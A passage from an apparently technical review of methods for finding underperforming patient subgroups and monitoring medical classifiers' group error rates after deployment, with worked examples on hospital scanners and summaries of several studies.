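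Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted Domino to form groups without labels. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and told the evaluator about only one. The adapted method found groups whose accuracy matched that of the subgroups with the other mark. When the task was to detect an enlarged heart on ordinary chest X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were at about 90%. None of the 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other diseases, had revealed groups with such low accuracy.

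Their most extreme result, a group of 738 skin images on which the classifier's accuracy was only 5%, needs more caution. Only 17 of these images showed malignant lesions, so nearly all the errors must have been benign lesions that the classifier called malignant. The search uses the classifier's predictions to form groups, and here it seems to have collected images with the same prediction. When a disease is rare, most positive predictions can be wrong even if the classifier works equally well on every kind of patient.

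### Clusters as substitute groups

If a program can assign cases to clusters without labels, a user can treat the clusters as groups. The bounds then cover any change in the mix of clusters, but they may not cover changes in the mix of patient groups that the user cares about.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, prove that a patient group's average loss is at most that of the worst cluster, provided the group consists of whole clusters. Their data do not meet this condition. They divided one set of skin images into seven clusters, and men made up between 39% and 70% of each. When a group is split across clusters, the bound can fail. Suppose there are two equally large clusters, each half women, and the classifier errs on 10% of the cases in each. If all the errors are on women, the error rate for women is 20%, twice that of the worst cluster.

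*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker condition, that each true group only has to be close to one of the inferred groups in total variation distance. The bound on a group's error rate rises by that distance. In the example with two clusters, women are at a distance of 0.50 from either cluster, so the bound for women would be 60%. A user also cannot measure the distance to a group that nobody has recorded.

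Clusters can still be useful for training. Masroor and colleagues tested six training methods designed to reduce differences between patient groups, using clusters instead of recorded groups. Five of the six reduced the average gap in AUROC between the best and worst patient group. The best method reduced it from 0.082 to 0.067.

### A search through hospital records

Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, apply a search method called AFISP to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They tested the model on 60,998 hospital stays in the Johns Hopkins network and chose 91 features that could define a subgroup, including age, sex, how the patient was admitted and more than 80 illnesses. AFISP works as follows:

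1. It estimates the model's expected loss from these features and finds the worst-performing subset of each size, such as the worst 5% or 10% of stays.
2. It selects the largest subset in which the AUROC is below a chosen minimum. The researchers used 0.944, the AUROC of a baseline model, which led to a subset of about 10%.
3. It fits simple rules that identify patients in this subset, such as "sepsis and anaemia". Each rule uses at most three features.
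4. It tests whether the AUROC among all patients who fit a rule is below the minimum, corrects for the number of rules, and drops rules with small effects.

Thirteen subgroups remained. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall, but 0.81 among 562 patients with anaemia and nonspecific lung disease, and 0.83 among 306 with sepsis and acute respiratory failure. Nine of the 13 subgroups were defined by rules that combined several features, so analysing one feature at a time would have missed them. Adding training cases from the worst subgroup improved the model's performance there, which suggests that a lack of data had caused much of the gap.

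The researchers compared AFISP with Slice Finder, a program that checked all 34,716 subgroups defined by one or two features. Slice Finder returned 748 poorly served subgroups, many of them overlapping, including all 13 that AFISP found. In 50 simulations with one planted subgroup, Slice Finder found it about 95% of the time and AFISP about 83%. AFISP is much faster when there are many features, and its list is short enough for a doctor to read, but it may miss more subgroups.

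A low AUROC within a subgroup doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate, since the overall AUROC also includes comparisons between very ill patients and healthier ones, which are probably easier. To use one of these subgroups in the reweighted error, a hospital would need the model's error rate in that subgroup at the threshold the hospital uses. It could calculate the subgroup's share of its own patients, because their illnesses are recorded.

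### Testing a found subgroup on fresh data

A search picks out subgroups because they look bad, and some look bad only by chance. In the earlier example with 100 groups of 50 cases, the highest observed error rate averaged 35% although every true rate was 20%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, note that most search methods report only an estimate for each subgroup, without a confidence interval or test. AFISP includes a test, but runs it on the same patients it searched. Most of its 13 findings are probably real, because the subgroups have hundreds of patients each and the gaps are so large, but the true gaps may be smaller than they appear.

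Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how misleading a search can be when data are scarce. They tested a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 115 questions about documents. They then searched some of the questions for a relationship between the model's errors and any of 34 properties of the questions, such as their subject, and kept the rest for checking. In the search data, the error rate differed by at least 10 percentage points for 20 of the properties. Only one of these differences was clearly larger than those the researchers got by shuffling the properties at random among the questions, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on the questions they had kept back.

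However, a subgroup that fails such a check may still be real. In simulations with similarly small samples, the main version of the procedure confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 4% of the time. The scanner developers have far more data. If they searched half of their 7,000 scans from A and suspected the women with surgical scars, the other half would contain about 175 such scans. An error rate of 42% on those would have a standard error of 3.7 points, so it would clearly be much higher than 2%.

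The developers don't need to split the data if they fix the possible subgroups in advance and use margins that hold for all of them at once. Cherian and Candès show how to calculate such margins, even for some infinite collections of subgroups.

### Subgroups that no search can rule out

Suppose the developers have recorded each woman's age band and hospital, and on scanner A, 5% of the women in every combination of the two have surgical scars. If nothing else affects the errors, every subgroup defined by these records has an error rate of 4%, so a search for subgroups with higher error rates would find none, however many scans it covered. At the network, where 30% of the women have scars, the error rate in each of those subgroups could be 14%.

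A search through the images might do better, since scars are visible. The hidden subgroup accounts for 147 of the 280 errors on scanner A, so a radiologist who reviewed the errors would probably notice it. But neither a radiologist nor a clustering program could identify a subgroup that doesn't show up in the images or the records, such as women who take a drug that nobody has recorded.

A search also can't find a subgroup that is missing from the source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model that does badly on patients with HIV but is tested on data with few or no such patients. The only remedy is to collect more varied cases and record more about them. In *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) advise developers to record the information that identifies relevant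 subsets and to make each subset large enough for meaningful results. They add that deciding which subsets are at risk takes extensive knowledge of how people will use the system.

### How often developers publish results by group

Even when developers have recorded the right groups, hospitals often cannot see the results. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) examined the package inserts of all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's medical device regulator had approved by the end of 2024. Package inserts are the official documents where doctors can read how well a product works.

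| Results reported separately by | Products (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Age, sex or ethnicity | 0 |
| Hospital or other test site | 0 |
| Make of scanner | 3 |

For 16 of the products, the insert gave the number of test cases but nothing about the patients. Kikuchi and colleagues looked only at package inserts, so some developers may have published more elsewhere.

One of the three products with results by make of scanner detects lung nodules on CT scans. It found 65% of nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Siemens and Canon scanners. False alarms per patient varied more, from 1.3 on Canon to 2.9 on Siemens according to the review's table, although its text gives 2.0 as the maximum. A hospital could use such figures to predict its own false alarms from its mix of scanners. The test included only 232 cases across four makes, so the differences in detection rate could easily be due to chance.

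Published results in the US have similar gaps. Kikuchi and colleagues cite an analysis of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices in which 95.5% of the regulatory summaries had no demographic data. Homeyer and colleagues describe evaluation on subsets as an important requirement for FDA approval, so developers may have results by group that the summaries omit. The FDA has issued guiding principles on transparency for such devices, and the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but a hospital that wants to calculate a reweighted error may still have to ask the developer for the number of cases and errors in each group.

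## How can unchanged group error rates be checked after deployment?

The hospital network can use the developers' counts for each scanner to calculate its expected error of 9.4%, then start using the classifier. After that, it needs to know whether the classifier still gets 4% of scans wrong on scanner A, 8% on B and 20% on C. It can most easily get evidence from the unlabelled scans it already has. Labels give the best evidence, but they take up radiologists' time and may take years to arrive.

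### Comparing inputs within each group

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same distribution. A common version measures how similar the cases are within each set and between the sets. It then shuffles the cases between the sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the original ones. If the network compared all its scans with all the source scans, the test would flag the new mix of scanners, even though the reweighted error already accounts for it.

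*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a test that ignores changes in the mix of groups. The user specifies a context that may change, such as the group. The test mainly compares cases with similar contexts, and when it shuffles cases between the two sets, it preserves their difference in mix. If the scanner type is recorded, for example, this means shuffling scans only with others from the same type of scanner. In a simulation with two groups that a clustering program had to infer, the test kept to its intended false-alarm rate when the group proportions changed. In an experiment with six broad classes of photographs, it detected changes within one or two classes more reliably than an ordinary test did.

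An input test can miss a harmful change. If pathologists adopted a broader definition of cancer, the scans would look the same but some of the correct labels would change. In a simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's positive predictive value fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal.

Harmless changes can also trigger alerts. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services that predicts hospital admissions from 48 features. In 2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in one feature, a blood test result. According to the paper, the shift could have affected the final score if the feature had been more important to the model.

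Testing three scanners every week at the 5% level would produce about eight false alarms a year by chance. A Bonferroni correction reduces these, but *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that it often makes real changes harder to detect. The population stability index, a popular measure, gave frequent false alarms on batches of fewer than about 200 cases, so a hospital with few scans from a machine may need to pool several weeks of scans.

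An alarm for scanner B is therefore mainly a reason to label some of its scans. According to the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), teams mostly monitor inputs and predictions, and only two of the reviewed sources reported monitoring the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

### Using results from past sites

If other hospitals have already used the classifier and measured its error, the developers can check how well group error rates carried over to them. Suppose one hospital took 60% of its scans on A, 30% on B and 10% on C. Its reweighted error was 6.8% and its measured error was 7.5%, a gap of 0.7 percentage points. The gaps at nine such hospitals, in order, were

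−0.9, −0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.3 points.

If the network is like a random draw from the same pool as the nine hospitals, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest gap. The network's gap then has at most a 10% chance of exceeding 2.3 points, so its error should be at most 11.7% with 90% probability. The measured gaps already include sampling error, so this bound needs no separate margin if the network measures its error on a similar number of scans. But the group error rates must come from hospitals other than these nine, or the gaps will tend to be too small.

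This is a simple case of a result by Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. For a fixed model and n past sites, the next site's value is at most the largest past value with probability at least n/(n + 1). A 95% guarantee therefore requires 19 past sites. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with only three medical centres. Accuracy was 89%, 80% and 61% when each centre was held out in turn. It warns that these results do not prove how the model would perform at a fourth centre.

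The assumption about the next site matters more than the arithmetic, because new customers may differ from past sites. For example, academic hospitals may be more willing to publish their results, while most new customers are community hospitals. Andrews and colleagues let the user limit how much the two groups can differ. If any kind of site can be between half and twice as likely among new customers as among past sites, the guarantee for nine sites falls from 90% to 9/(9 + 4), or about 69%.

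Past results are also weak evidence about new events. The software update that raised scanner B's error rate to 16% gave the network a gap of 2.8 points, larger than any of the nine. If those hospitals measured their errors before the update, their results could not have reflected it.

Some evidence suggests that differences between sites are too large to ignore. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined two projects that repeated the same studies at many sites, and found that prediction intervals contained the true result too rarely when they assumed identical distributions at every site. The paper also found that the observed shift in inputs helped bound the unobserved shift in outcomes given those inputs. If classifiers behave similarly, a hospital with unusual scans should allow for a larger gap than one with familiar scans. Developers could check this if more sites published their results,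 as the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* encourages.

### Labelling a random sample from each group

Labels for a random sample of the network's scans from scanner B test directly whether e_B has changed. The number needed depends mostly on the size of the rise that the network wants to detect. For a one-sided 5% test that detects a rise from e to e' with 80% probability,

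n = [ (1.645 √(e(1 − e)) + 0.842 √(e'(1 − e'))) / (e' − e) ]².

For a rise from 8% to 12%, this gives about 320 labels. The classifier would make about 26 errors on 320 scans if its error rate were still 8%, and the network would raise an alarm at 34 or more errors.

| Scanner | Labels to detect a rise of 2 points | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from 4% | 680 | 190 | 55 |
| B, from 8% | 1,220 | 320 | 90 |
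| C, from 20% | 2,530 | 650 | 170 |

Halving the rise in error to be detected roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, so detecting a slight decline in accuracy takes far more labels than detecting a serious failure. The formula also assumes that the old error rate is known exactly, but Scanner B's 8% is an estimate from 2,500 scans. Allowing for its sampling error raises the number of labels needed from 320 to roughly 370.

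Passing the test doesn't prove that the error rate is unchanged. If the classifier made 26 errors on the 320 scans, the exact 95% upper limit would still be about 11%. The network should use this limit, not the old 8%, to update its bound.

The sample must also be random, because labeling only the women whom the classifier recalled would uncover few of the cancers it missed. Labels may also come too late. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a monitor with immediate labels detected the decline soon after it began. When labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the monitor never detected the decline within the simulated period.

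### Dividing a label budget

If the network can obtain 1,000 labels and wants the most precise estimate of its overall error, it can use Neyman's rule again, which is also the starting point for *TS-Neyman* (2026). The table compares Neyman's rule with two simpler ways to divide the labels.

| Division | A | B | C | Standard error of the overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to scans | 400 | 350 | 250 | 0.90 points |
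| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.87 points |
| Neyman | 287 | 347 | 366 | 0.86 points |

The differences are small here, so the network can divide the labels to suit its other aims. If it wants to detect a four-point rise on each scanner, for example, it would need 190, 320 and 650 labels, or 1,160 in total.

Neyman's rule is awkward to use in an audit because it relies on the error rates that the audit is supposed to check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls it an "oracle" method for this reason. If the error rate on A had jumped to 20%, dividing the labels using the old 4% would give A too few. *TS-Neyman* instead updates the division as labels arrive. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) also uses updated error rates, but mixes the resulting division with sampling in proportion to each group's number of remaining cases, so that a group is still checked even if its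 error rate looked low earlier.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

When true labels are scarce, a second model can help estimate a group's error rate more precisely. Suppose it labels 5,000 of the network's scans from scanner B and disagrees with the classifier on 10% of them. Radiologists establish the true labels of another 300 scans. The classifier is wrong on 12% of those, but the second model disagrees with it on only 9%, so the disagreement rate is 3 points too low. Adding those 3 points to the 10% gives an estimated error rate of 13%.

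This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because its mistakes affect both the 10% and the 9% and cancel out. A good second model makes the estimate less variable. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use this method to monitor a classifier over time. They multiply the second model's contribution by a factor η:

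estimated error = η × (judged error, unlabelled cases) + true error, labelled cases − η × (judged error, labelled cases).

The method sets η from earlier data and lowers it when the second model's judgements are only weakly related to real errors. At η = 0, the method uses only the true labels.

The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the source error plus a chosen tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so checking often doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm. This guarantee holds no matter how the data change or how good the second model is, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample at each step.

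In their tests, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step:

| Test | Error passes the limit | Alarm, labels and predictions | Alarm, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by about a fifth in the image test and an eighth in the other. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm in the image test. Alarms came earlier with better second models. On the language-model task, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five models and at step 450 with the strongest. These savings are useful but modest. Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms.

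The hospital network needs a separate monitor for each scanner. The new mix alone should raise the overall error from 5.8% to 9.4%, and a single monitor for all scans could not distinguish that rise from a change in a scanner's own error rate. The network should also restart the monitors from time to time, because an average since deployment responds slowly to late changes. If scanner B's error rate rose by 4 points after 1,000 steps without a change, its average would take another 1,000 steps to rise by 2 points.

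### Explaining a measured decline

Once the network has labels for every scanner, it can split the rise in error into a part due to new proportions and a part due to changed group error rates. This is harder when the cases differ in many features, some of which occur in only one population. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare error rates only on cases that are reasonably common in both. With p(x) and q(x) for the frequency of features x in source and target, they define a shared population in which the frequency of x is proportional to

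p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The change in error is then the sum of three steps:

1. Keep the source's error rates and move from the source's cases to the shared ones.
2. Stay on the shared cases and replace the source's error rates with the target's.
3. Keep the target's error rates and move from the shared cases to the target's.

The weights come from a classifier that distinguishes source cases from target cases, as in weighting by features. The method also works with recorded groups in place of features. After the update to scanner B, the three steps would account for 1.0, 2.6 and 2.7 points of the network's 6.4-point rise. If the group error rates were unchanged, only the second step's contribution would be zero.

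Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They trained it in West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, and applied it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61%. The three steps accounted for 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points of the decline, so most of it occurred among people with similar recorded features. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which is higher in Maryland, and a new model that included it was 70% accurate there. The missing variable had looked like a change in the rule linking features to outcomes. The decomposition identified the right kind of problem, but an analyst who didn't know that education was missing would have had to guess it.

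An average decline can also hide a much larger one in part of the population. SHIFT, a method by Singh and colleagues, looks for such cases. The user chooses a minimum subgroup size and the largest acceptable decline. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test whether its decline exceeds the limit, with separate tests for changed inputs and changed outcomes. If either test finds an excessive decline, SHIFT then checks whether a change in one or a few variables could explain it.

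Researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, which they had trained at an academic hospital and moved to a hospital serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The leading explanation for the decline was the number of earlier emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test for changed inputs no longer found a significant decline in any subgroup.

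A negative result from SHIFT is weaker evidence. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected a harmful change in inputs in 94% of runs but a harmful change in outcomes in only 56%. Its second stage lists a variable as a possible explanation for the decline unless the data rule it out, so with little data the list may include unrelated variables.

### Separating population change from faulty data

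Faulty records can make group error rates appear to change even when the classifier works as before. Suppose the network's software records a fifth of the scans from C as coming from A. The recorded mix is then 45% A, 35% B and 20% C, which gives a reweighted error of 8.6% instead of 9.4%. An audit would find an error rate of 5.8% on scans recorded as coming from A, instead of 4%. The remedy is to correct the records, since retraining the classifier would not fix them.

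Leest and colleagues try to separate such faults from real population change before labels arrive. In their example, a music service's records show more customers with no listening activity. Either customers have stopped listening, which makes them more likely to cancel, or the software has failed to link customers to their activity and filled in zeros. The researchers compare two estimates of a model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. One uses weighting, which assumes the customers have changed. The other uses label transfer, which gives new records the labels of matching old ones and so assumes only the records have changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

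| What changed | No adjustment | Weighting | Label transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Links between records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right, and when both things changed, making no adjustment was better than either.

Their own method uses the software's logs, which can show, for example, how often a link failed. It introduces the same fault into labelled source data, then weights those data to match the new population, using only information that the fault did not affect. It then runs the model on these data and compares the model's predictions with the known labels. In their tests with simulated missing values, the average gap in estimated accuracy was 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 when they only reproduced the fault.

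The same method can estimate how much a repair would help, by running the model with and without the fault. In one week of the music-service test, many customers' profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have improved the predictions very little. Correcting a fault in the payment data would have helped more.

In most of these experiments, the researchers specified for the method which faults they had introduced. When they introduced four at once but specified only some of them, the estimates became less accurate with each fault they left unspecified. The weighting also assumes that outcomes for a given kind of customer stay the same, and checking that assumption still requires new labels.
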